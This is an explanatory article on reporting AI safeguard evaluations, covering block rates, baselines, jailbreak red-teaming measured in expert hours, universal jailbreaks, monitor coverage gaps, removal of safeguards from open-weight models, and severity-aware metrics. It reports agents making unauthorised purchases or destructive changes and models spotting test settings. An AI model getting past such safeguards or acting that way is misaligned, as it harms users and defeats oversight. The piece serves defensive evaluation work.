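# How AI safety evaluations should report partial or uneven mitigation of harms

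## What safeguards do and how they are tested

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting a harm. Companies that build chat assistants, coding tools and other AI systems test their safeguards before and after release and publish some of the results. A published result might be a single line, such as "the safeguard blocks 95% of harmful requests" (the figure is invented).

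The statement that a safeguard "blocks 95% of harmful requests" leaves out most of what a reader needs to rely on it. Harmful requests range from help with a phone scam to help with a nerve agent, and a test set made up mostly of scam requests could yield 95% even if every weapons request got through. To know what the safeguard changed, the reader also needs to know how the system would have answered without it. The answers to the other 5% may be no more useful than a web search, or they may be working instructions. The reader also cannot judge how certain the result is without knowing how many requests the testers sent and how they decided that a request was blocked.

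These gaps matter because the case for releasing some systems now rests on safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Since the companies could not argue that the models lacked this ability, they had to argue that the safeguards would keep people from using it. A reader who overestimates the safeguards will therefore think the case for release is stronger than it is.

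### The safeguards of a deployed system

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* covers "misuse safeguards", the technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a system. More broadly, the term "safeguards" also includes measures against harm that a system causes without any user intending it. A deployed system usually has several safeguards.

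Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers train the model on examples of requests it should decline, paired with good refusals, and then reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that this training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying abilities. A model that declines a plain request may therefore still answer the same request in another form. Training can also make the model too cautious, so that it refuses ordinary medical questions. The block rate, or share of harmful requests blocked, does not reveal this on its own, because a system that refuses everything has a block rate of 100%.

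The filters around a model are usually separate AI models, called classifiers, that sort text into allowed and forbidden. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with two filters. The input filter checks each request, rejects harmful ones and logs the incident. If a request passes, the output filter examines the request and the answer together and can block the answer. Each filter needs a threshold for stepping in, and a stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also raises more false alarms.

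Developers use monitoring to find misuse that filters miss in the moment. They keep logs and search them later for patterns that no single exchange would reveal, and human reviewers look at the doubtful cases. Human review is slow and hard to scale, and it exposes users' conversations to strangers. Developers also use these records to decide which accounts to ban. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends users who keep sending suspicious requests, then warns them, then bans them, and in the worst cases reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under a new name. A ban comes too late to stop answers the user already has, but it makes a long search for gaps in the safeguards harder.

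Systems that act, for example by running code or changing files, also need limits on their actions. Developers can run such a system in a sandbox, a computing environment with little or no access to anything outside it, or require a person's approval before the system runs code.

The AI Security Institute's blog post *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which accompanies the principles, sorts safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, prevent people who already have access from eliciting harmful behaviour. Access safeguards keep those people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards, such as the repair of newly found gaps, keep the other two kinds working over time. These distinctions help clarify the invented line about 95%, in which "the safeguard" could mean one filter or all the safeguards together. A tester who sends prompts through an account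 that nobody will ban measures only system safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards individually, to locate the weak component, and together, which comes closer to real conditions and can expose faults that arise only from the combination.

### How testers try to defeat them

In the cheapest test, testers write a fixed set of requests that the system should refuse, send them all, and count the harmful answers. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used 264 such requests in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 24 for each of eleven harm categories, which are named classes of harm that testers examine and report separately. The categories include violent crime, privacy, defamation, and suicide and self-harm. They sent the requests to eight AI systems, first in plain form and then after applying known jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a system to answer what it should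 refuse.

A fixed set of requests allows comparison between systems and over time. It becomes less informative once developers know the prompts, because they can train a model to refuse exactly those and little else. Maple and colleagues keep their jailbreaks secret partly for this reason and partly because a published set would help attackers. Their test covers only jailbreaks that somebody had already found, each in a single message, whereas a real attacker can read the refusal and try again.

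A red team is a group of people who play the part of a persistent attacker. The developer pays or otherwise rewards them for trying to defeat the safeguards without doing harm. Members may be employees, who know the system well but share the company's blind spots, or specialists from outside firms. Some developers also run bounty programmes that pay anyone who reports a new jailbreak. Because real attackers may be numerous and patient, many developers give the red team at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, so that the result errs on the side of caution.

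A red team can report how long it takes to get harmful requests answered, rather than a percentage. In Clymer and colleagues' procedure, experts on the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-team member then tries to get answers to them, in any order and with any input, while the testers record the hours. This produces a curve for each member showing how many requests were fulfilled over time. Enforcing bans would disrupt the test, since members would spend their days opening new accounts. The testers therefore leave the accounts open, tell members when they would have been banned, and add the hours it would have taken to get a new account to their recorded time. A separate team works out how many hours to add. The results apply to a particular type of attacker, in this case a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and would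 be a poor guide to what a well-funded group could do.

Both methods often produce too many answers for people to read, so testers give much of the judging to an automated grader, an AI model that applies a written marking scheme to each answer. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that this can introduce further error. Maple and colleagues checked their graders against human judgements and found that the graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, which makes a safeguard look worse than it is. A grader that missed harmful answers would make it look better than it is. They also left one of their twelve jailbreaks out of the figures because the graders could not handle it.

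The marking scheme matters as much as the grader. Maple and colleagues have each answer marked as a violation or not. Clymer and colleagues propose a scale from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same system gives without safeguards. An answer that contains half of what the unprotected system would have given scores 0.5 on this scale. Under a yes-or-no scheme, the same answer counts as either a full failure or no failure, depending on the testers' threshold, so two teams could report different block rates from identical answers.

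AI agents are tested differently because the harm lies in what they do. Bengio and colleagues define an agent as an AI system that carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight, using tools to do things such as create files or take actions on the web. Testers give the agent a task in a computer environment with ordinary software and check afterwards what has changed. NIST describes exercises in which a model tries to break into a remote server set up for the purpose. Grading can be more objective than with text, since the model either broke in or did not. But the environment has to resemble the real one, and the model has to behave in it as it would outside. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. Results from chat prompts cannot replace agent tests. The benchmark of Maple and colleagues excludes agents,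 and a system that refuses to describe a crime in a chat window might still take part in one when it has tools and a longer task.

### Failure rate, baseline and residual risk

The failure rate is the share of test cases in which the system produced the harmful output or action:

failure rate = harmful outputs or actions ÷ test cases

If testers send 1,000 harmful requests and get 50 harmful answers, the failure rate is 5% and the block rate is 95%. (All numbers in this example are invented.) To learn what the safeguard contributed, they also need a baseline, the result for the same system on the same test without the safeguard. Developers often call it the pre-mitigation result. If the unprotected system gives 900 harmful answers, the safeguard has cut the failure rate from 90% to 5%. If it gives 60 because the model knows too little to help with the rest, the safeguard has cut the rate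 from 6% to 5%, and the model's ignorance accounts for nearly all of the block rate. A developer could report a 95% block rate in both cases, but in the second, a more knowledgeable model behind the same safeguard might fail far more often.

Safeguard evaluations use different baselines, and some are hard to obtain. Clymer and colleagues use a version of the assistant that its developer has trained to answer every request. Outsiders who can reach only the public system have no such version to test. For Maple and colleagues, the baseline is the protected system's result on plain requests, before any jailbreak. Across their systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under jailbreaks. That difference measures how much protection the jailbreaks removed, but it doesn't show how the systems would have done without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues also compare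 the assistant's risk with the risk that would exist if nobody had released it. A release can make the world more dangerous even if safeguards make the assistant much safer than an unprotected version.

A failure rate does not by itself measure risk, even when the rate and its baseline are both sound. Engineers have a settled definition of risk. *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51 and published by the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, defines it as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia, uses the same wording in its entry *risk* (2013), taken from the guide's 1999 edition. NIST defines the risk of AI misuse in nearly the same terms, as a composite of a harm's probability and its magnitude. A safeguard can affect either the probability or the severity of harm, but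 a block rate is evidence only about the probability.

The failure rate covers only part of the probability of harm. In Guide 51, that probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event then occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage. For a chat assistant, exposure corresponds roughly to how often real users make the harmful request, and the failure rate describes what happens once they have made it. Whether a harmful answer leads to injury depends on further steps outside the system, such as getting hold of materials. Guide 51's definition of harm needs to be widened when it is applied to AI instead of machinery, because it covers only harm to people's health, property and the environment, while AI testers also count harms such as defamation and breaches of privacy.

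Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguard in place. Guide 51 assumes that some risk always remains, so ISO/IEC advise writers of standards to avoid the word "safe" where they can. The public tends to take it to mean protection from every hazard. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" because "protective" implies less. The invented line about 95% does show that some risk remains, but readers have to guess how much.

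### Who writes the results and who acts on them

Most published results come from developers, usually in a system card, a document released alongside a new model that describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards it has. Some of the evidence never leaves the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rules, under which staff compile a "Safeguards Report" that maps each route to severe harm to the safeguards against it and details how well they work. An internal group then judges whether the safeguards suffice for release. The system card describes work that the company has already used to make this decision, and its readers seldom have the full record.

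Government institutes and independent organisations also test safeguards. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute describes its extensive safeguard evaluations and how it has tried to tie their results more closely to decisions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares how well the safeguards of leading models withstand widely accessible jailbreaks. It covers weapons and offensive hacking, but not fraud or self-harm.

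The people who act on these results want different things from them. A deployer, meaning a company that builds a product on someone else's model, inherits the model's weaknesses. NIST advises deployers to start with the developer's information and then manage the risks of their own setting. A firm that offers homework help to teenagers has little use for a block rate over all harmful requests if it cannot find the rate for self-harm. Governments use test results to shape policy and to press companies to fix problems. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute's findings inform its day-to-day dealings with AI companies and national security partners. Regulators in a few jurisdictions have also begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal duties. Ordinary users have the least information, since they rarely read system cards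 and may see only a headline figure such as 95%.

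## Four ways in which protection can be incomplete

A developer that calls a risk "partially mitigated" may mean any of four things. The developer may have deliberately left the harm out of a safeguard's scope. The safeguard may cover the harm but sometimes fail to prevent it. It may work in the company's own app but not for customers who reach the model through an API. Or the safeguard may stop casual users but do little against skilled ones.

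The difference affects what a deployer should do. A deployer worried mainly about harms outside the scope needs its own safeguard, because a higher block rate from the developer will not help. If it is worried about skilled attackers, it may do better to restrict who gets an account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an example of each.

### Harms left out of scope

OpenAI scans every conversation with Astra for misuse in two steps. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model identifies what kind of threat, if any, the answer poses and blocks high-risk answers. A request for help writing a fake charity appeal involves none of these topics, so the second model never checks the answer. Whether the user gets help then depends on other measures, such as Astra's refusal training.

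A developer may have good reasons for leaving such a gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that harm categories with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a strict filter interferes less with legitimate use. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but many have one to ask for help with a fundraising letter. Unless the developer names what it left out, however, readers cannot tell whether the omission was deliberate and may not notice it. For this monitor, OpenAI could write: "The misuse monitor screens for biological, chemical and cyber threats only. It does not screen for fraud, which we address by other means."

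### Harms in scope that still get through

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, sent Astra requests that it thought the system should refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra, with safeguards in place, refused 82.9% of them, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in six got a substantive answer. OpenAI intends its safeguards to cover biological misuse, so these answers are failures within the safeguards' scope, and further work could reduce them.

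Failures may be spread unevenly across requests. The UK AI Security Institute found that even within one misuse category, systems answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. If failures cluster, some requests succeed every time and others never do, so the system offers no protection against the first group. A reader who sees "82.9%" may instead assume that every request has a one-in-six chance of success.

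Protection also depends on how many attempts an attacker makes. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. OpenAI has since reported that Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with the Key Update's because OpenAI averages over single queries, while the Key Update counts runs of ten attempts.

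For the SecureBio result, a developer could write, "In SecureBio's test, with its safeguards on, the system answered 17.1% of the biological requests it should have refused." The developer should also report how many times the testers tried each request and, if it knows, which topics account for the failures.

### Protection that holds only for some routes or users

OpenAI runs another monitor for misalignment, meaning cases where an agent departs from what its user asked, for example by making destructive changes that nobody requested. The protection it gives customers depends on the interface. In ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool, the monitor can pause or end a conversation. When customers use the Responses API, a programming interface, in a way that leaves no link between requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI does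 not apply the monitor to the Chat Completions API, on the grounds that the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there.

Protection also varies between users, often by design. Verified security professionals can use a setting called Daybreak Blue, under which Astra completes 92% of tasks that involve building a trial attack on a software flaw, compared with 2.4% otherwise. The developer loosened this limit so that defenders can check which flaws need fixing first. Users under 18 face stricter limits on topics such as self-harm, and accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk face stricter limits on hacking. A single refusal rate for hacking requests could not be accurate for all of these groups.

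Language and conversation length can leave similar gaps. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a monitoring model may not understand every language that a more capable main model can use. Some of OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence use conversations where no single message reveals the danger, so a filter that reads one message at a time could miss it.

OpenAI could state the limits of its misalignment monitor like this: "The monitor covers ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API, although it cannot pause some Responses API conversations. It does not cover the Chat Completions API." A developer that has tested a mitigation only in short English conversations should say so, because good results there are weak evidence that it works in Hindi or at the hundredth message.

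### Protection that stops casual users but not skilled ones

OpenAI's current safeguards against biological misuse focus on novices who want to produce a known pathogen, and the company has only begun to prepare for the harder case of experts who want to create a new one. It reasons that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so refusals, blocks and bans can hinder the attacker even if the model occasionally answers a prohibited request. OpenAI does not claim that these measures stop everyone. It thinks any model of this kind is likely to have universal jailbreaks, which work on many different prohibited requests without redesign, and it tries to make them hard to find.

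To judge whether the company has succeeded, readers need to know the evasion effort, meaning the time, money or skill it takes to get past a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute measures it in expert working time. In its December 2025 Trends Report, it compared two leading models released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The later model took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The Institute describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort.

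The Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Once its experts have one, they get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The seven hours are therefore a delay, after which the safeguards in the test offer an attacker little further resistance. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but it gives no measured time for novices. The 10-minute result for the earlier model suggests that novices would no longer be slow if somebody published the jailbreak.

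A developer with this evidence should write: "An expert needed over seven hours to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse. We have not measured how long a novice would need."

### How effort varies between categories and companies

The 40-fold difference comes from one of the most heavily defended harm categories. Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, compared categories within a single model in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). His team needed about five hours to break the model's safeguards for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories, a 30-fold gap. Davies attributes the gap to companies choosing to invest in safeguards for a small subset of requests. He thinks this also explains why a model can look robust in its system card while people on social media are already posting toxic output from it. The system card and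 the posts can both be accurate because they concern different requests.

Protection also varies between companies. Davies's team broke some providers' latest models in about 30 minutes and others in about five hours. The UK AI Security Institute found a large difference between two recent models even on biological misuse alone. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition to attack AI systems, scores on a standard test of ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. A buyer therefore cannot infer good protection from a model's general ability or from the same company's results in another category.

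Newer figures are scarce. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Strong protection may have spread beyond biology, which would fit OpenAI's choice of cybersecurity as one of its two specially monitored areas. But getting "hacking tips" is a looser standard than finding a universal jailbreak, so the figure does not show how much protection has changed since 2025.

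All these times are approximate. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A system that takes a better-equipped team five hours to break in 2026 could therefore be better protected than one that took five hours in 2025.

### Where a blocked person goes next

Displacement happens when a safeguard blocks someone and they turn to a less protected category, route or provider. Someone who cannot get help with one kind of attack may ask about another, or may try the API after the web app refuses. The comparison announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found very uneven safeguards across companies, and FAR.AI warns that when one model refuses a request, attackers can take it to another.

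How much this weakens protection depends on what the person wants. Suppose that in one month 600 people ask an assistant for help with scam emails, 300 for help with harassing an acquaintance and 100 for help with forging a prescription. (All numbers in this example and the next are invented.) Without safeguards, the assistant would help all 1,000. The safeguards block 90% of the scam requests, half of the harassment requests and none of the forgery requests, and the people they block give up. The assistant then helps 60 + 150 + 100 = 310 people. If the developer raises the block rate for harassment to 90%, the total falls to 190. The lack of protection against forgery doesn't reduce this gain, because someone who wants to harass a former colleague has no use for a forged prescription. When misuse is opportunistic and the categories are unrelated, as here, the total reduction in misuse is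 the sum of the reductions in each category.

Now suppose that a determined thief wants money from one company's bank account and could use malicious software, an imitated voice or a false invoice. Getting past the assistant's safeguards takes 200 hours for the software, 100 for the voice and 2 for the invoice. The thief will choose the invoice:

effort needed = smallest of (200, 100, 2) = 2 hours

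When a determined person can use any of several methods, the protection is only as strong as the weakest safeguard. Doubling the effort required for the software and the voice would not delay the thief, but raising the invoice figure to 50 hours would make the task take 25 times as long. The average of about 101 hours would therefore badly mislead the company. The same applies if the thief is choosing between three companies' models instead of three methods.

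The clearest weak route is through an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download. According to the UK AI Security Institute, users can cheaply remove such a model's refusal training and disable any added monitors, and the developer cannot repair copies it no longer hosts. The published summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In 2026 the institute also found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

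It is harder to show that people switch to other tools when a protected system blocks them. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This is consistent with displacement, but some offenders may have started with those tools and never tried a protected system. To measure displacement directly, researchers would have to find out what people did after a refusal.

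### Concentrating protection on the worst harms

Narrow protection may seem to achieve little if some people go elsewhere. A person set on causing harm can avoid the biological requests that take five hours to unlock and choose another kind of request that takes ten minutes. They may also get an answer from another company's model if the first one refuses. A developer could then publish excellent results in one category while total harm hardly changed.

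This objection is strongest when a person can get the same dangerous help from another provider. It is weaker when the person has to switch to a different harm, which may be much less serious. Someone who cannot get help with a pathogen and turns to fraud may ruin several families but will not start an epidemic. A developer with limited staff and computing power can therefore prevent more harm by concentrating on pathogens than by dividing its effort equally, even if many of the people it blocks turn to fraud.

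Strict protection everywhere would also burden legitimate users. In SecureBio's test, Astra refused more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also allowed fewer harmless ones (95.3%, compared with 99% for Sol). A developer may accept blocking more harmless requests to prevent biological weapons, but not in a category where nearly all requests are innocent and the harm is smaller.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems partly address the problem of other providers, because they can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to obtain. This delay, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", gives governments and companies time to strengthen their defences. Its value depends on how long it lasts and whether anyone uses it. For hacking, the delay seems to be shrinking. The gap between open and closed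 models is four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Developers might lengthen the delay by removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models. The Institute assessed this method on protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, but not necessarily durable once somebody trains the model further.

Concentrating on the worst harms is therefore a reasonable policy. The case for it is stronger when a blocked user's alternatives are lesser harms than when another company offers the same help. The policy does not justify leaving the categories with weaker protection out of the report.

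### What a scope statement contains

A scope statement tells readers which harms, actors and uses a safeguard should cover and which it should not. It needs to name the harm, the actor, the access route, the exclusions and the date. For an invented assistant called Larch, the developer might write:

> As of 1 March 2026, the filters on Larch 3 are meant to stop people without laboratory training from getting instructions for making biological weapons. They cover English and Spanish conversations in the web app. They do not cover chemical weapons, fraud or self-harm, or any use through the programming interface. We have not tested them against trained biologists.

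A report should define the harm as narrowly as the test did. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of the Trends Report, describes the increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That passage does not mention that the figure came from tests on biological misuse, so a reader could easily apply it to every harm. Adding "for biological misuse" would have prevented this.

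A report should describe the actor's skill, resources and any special permissions. "People without laboratory training" is more useful than "malicious users" because readers can check whether the testers resembled the people the safeguard is meant to stop. The report should also specify the access route, including the interface and languages. If users can download the model, the developer should exclude modified copies from the claim of protection, since its filters and account bans do not apply to them.

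The developer should distinguish two kinds of exclusion: harms or uses the safeguard does not cover, and conditions nobody has tested. Larch's filters do not cover chemical weapons, so a deployer knows it needs another safeguard for them. Nobody has tested the filters against trained biologists, so they might work well or badly, and a deployer that needs to know should ask for a test.

A report should give the date along with the model's exact name, because developers change safeguards and add new models under similar names. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of its Astra system card. On 22 September 2026 it added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which have the safeguards it built for the GPT-5.6 generation. In a test with production filters off, Astra refused 98.2% of jailbreak attempts in the most severe biological category, GPT-6 Sol refused 81.3% and GPT-6 Luna refused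 73.0%. If a developer gave Astra's result as the figure for "GPT-6", people using Luna would think its refusal rate was 25 percentage points higher than it is.

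## Lowering the chance of a harm and lowering its severity

The refusal rates for Astra, Sol and Luna show how often each model gives a prohibited answer, but not how much damage those answers could do. A safeguard can make a harm less likely or less severe.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is the average amount of harm that a system would cause over some period, such as a month. Within one harm category it depends on how often people make the harmful request (exposure), how often the system then fails (the failure rate) and how bad the average failure is (mean severity given failure). The total adds up the categories:

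expected harm = sum over harm categories of (exposure × failure rate × mean severity given failure)

Suppose that people ask an assistant for help with fraud 10,000 times a month, that it helps in 2% of cases, and that victims lose $300 on average each time it does. (These numbers are invented.) The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.02 × $300 = $60,000 a month. The developer could halve this loss by banning enough fraudsters to halve the requests, by using a better filter so that the assistant helps in only 1% of cases, or by making its answers less useful so that victims lose $150 on average.

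The $300 has to be an average over all failures, including the many cases where the user never acts on the answer. Otherwise the formula counts every harmful answer as a completed crime. Adding up different categories also requires a common scale, so someone has to decide how many dollars of fraud are as bad as one injury.

Developers can estimate part of expected harm from real use. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. This forecast combines exposure and failure rate, but a reader would also need to know how bad those answers were to calculate expected harm.

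### Which factor a safeguard changes

A filter mainly changes the failure rate, because it blocks some answers and lets the rest through unaltered. Severity can still change if the filter catches some failures more readily than others. Astra's misuse monitor, for example, blocks answers that it classes as high-risk, so the failures that remain should be less severe on average. Bans and identity checks mainly reduce exposure, because they keep some people from making the request.

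Other safeguards limit the damage from failures without making them less frequent. An assistant may discuss a dangerous subject in general terms but leave out the quantities and steps that someone would need to cause harm. A shopping agent with a $200 spending limit may buy the wrong thing as often as before, but the limit caps the loss. Backups let users recover files that an agent deletes by mistake.

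Asking the user for approval, by contrast, can prevent an action altogether. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with and without a policy that tells them when to get the user's consent, for example before a purchase. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. These are failure rates, and OpenAI does not give the sums involved, so a reader cannot tell how serious the remaining transactions were.

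Claims of reduced severity need some caution when the user is hostile, because someone who gets a general answer can ask a follow-up question or look for the missing detail elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's tests with universal jailbreaks also showed that an answer obtained by bypassing a safeguard is not necessarily less useful.

Failures can also build on one another. If severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, as OpenAI argues, a single harmful answer does little damage by itself. Ten such answers may lead to nothing if they go to ten different people, but could complete a plan if they all go to one person. The formula above adds failures as though they were independent, so for this kind of attack testers should count completed chains as well as harmful answers.

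### When mean severity misleads

Suppose that testers send a system 1,000 harmful requests and 100 of them fail. Of these failures, 80 are mild, with a severity of 1, and 20 are severe, with a severity of 10. The total harm is 80 × 1 + 20 × 10 = 280. The developer then tries two safeguards. (All numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Mild failures | Severe failures | All failures | Total harm | Mean severity of failures |
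|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 80 | 20 | 100 | 280 | 2.8 |
| Safeguard A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 210 | 7.0 |
| Safeguard B | 95 | 5 | 100 | 145 | 1.45 |

Safeguard A cuts failures by 70% but reduces harm by only 25%, because all 20 severe failures remain. Safeguard B turns 15 severe failures into mild ones, which reduces harm by 48% but leaves the number of failures unchanged. A developer that reported only failure rates would show a large improvement for A and none for B.

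Mean severity doesn't solve the problem. Under Safeguard A it rises from 2.8 to 7, although the system causes less harm. It can also fall when harm increases. If a change left the 20 severe failures in place and added 100 mild ones, total harm would rise from 280 to 380 but mean severity would fall from 2.8 to 1.9, so a developer could truthfully report that its failures had become less severe on average.

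Mean severity is misleading in these cases because it is averaged over failures, and the safeguard changes how many failures there are. The number of requests tested stays fixed, so a report that gives mean severity should also give the number of severe failures per request tested. Here, that rate is 20 in 1,000 without a safeguard, 20 in 1,000 with A and 5 in 1,000 with B.

The ranking of A and B also depends on how much worse a severe failure is than a mild one. If a severe failure counts as *w* mild ones, total harm is 10 + 20*w* under A and 95 + 5*w* under B. B is therefore better when *w* is above about 5.7, and A is better when it is lower. If a developer publishes the counts of mild and severe failures, readers can do this calculation with their own value of *w*.

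Vaccine researchers have long reported both effects, giving protection against severe disease separately from protection against milder outcomes, such as infection or any symptomatic illness. In a trial of a single-dose Covid-19 vaccine by Sadoff, Gray and colleagues (2021), 66 vaccinated people and 193 people given a placebo became at least moderately ill 28 or more days after the injection. For severe or critical illness, the numbers were 5 and 34. The groups were nearly equal in size, and the reported protection was 66% against moderate or worse illness and 85% against severe or critical illness. Both percentages compare everyone in the two groups, not only those who fell ill, so they avoid the problem with mean severity.

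The comparison with vaccines fails where someone is trying to cause harm. Unlike a virus, an attacker can respond to a refusal by switching to a less protected category, which changes both exposure and the failure rate. A vaccine's trial results are therefore a better guide to its results in a similar population than a safeguard's test results are to its performance against attackers. The comparison works better for accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, because nobody is trying to cause the failure.

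### OpenAI's safe-completions study

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the most detailed published attempt to lower severity through training. It starts from a weakness of refusal training, which teaches a model to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse, so a model that misjudges a request may give all the information asked for. OpenAI's o3 model gave a full technical answer to one question about setting off fireworks but refused another that asked for the same information, because the second sounded more suspicious.

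Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless question, general guidance without operational detail where the policy restricts the subject, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the next stage the model writes its own answers to safety-related prompts, and two grading models score each one from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline, minor one. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's wider interests by offering good alternatives. Training rewards the product of the two:

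reward = helpfulness × safety

Some invented scores illustrate the effect. A complete and dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and useful general guidance 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model learns to prefer guidance to both. An answer that goes slightly too far might get 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is less than guidance gets but more than a bare refusal does. The reward could therefore lead a model to make mild mistakes more often and severe ones less often, as Safeguard B does.

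OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. Previously, the model refused requests that came too close to seeking advice on wrongdoing. The decision now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods unless the user has expressed a clear intent to do harm.

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. The only intended difference was that one model learned to refuse and the other learned safe-completion. The production pair was o3, which OpenAI trained with refusals, and GPT-5 Thinking, which it trained with safe-completions. People used the production models, but those models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so comparing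 them cannot isolate the effect of the new training.

The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Two-thirds concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest were about hate, sexual content and sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. Automated graders marked each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. They also sorted the prompts by apparent intent into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning that the request looked legitimate but a detailed enough answer could do harm.

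In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point for malicious ones, where the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of just refusing. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 for every kind of intent, by 9 percentage points for dual-use prompts and 10 for malicious ones.

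In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably of low severity. If so, this is the trade-off we would expect from the reward, and whether it is a good one depends on how many severe failures it eliminated.

The researchers had another AI model rate the harm in each answer as negligible, low, moderate, or high, without showing it OpenAI's policy. Among unsafe answers, both safe-completion models had a smaller share rated moderate or high than their refusal-trained counterparts. The share rated high fell most clearly for malicious prompts. For benign and dual-use prompts, the shift was mostly from moderate to low or negligible.

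A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. In the controlled pair, both models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model was roughly half a point more helpful. In the production pair, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were of moderate or high harm (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's.

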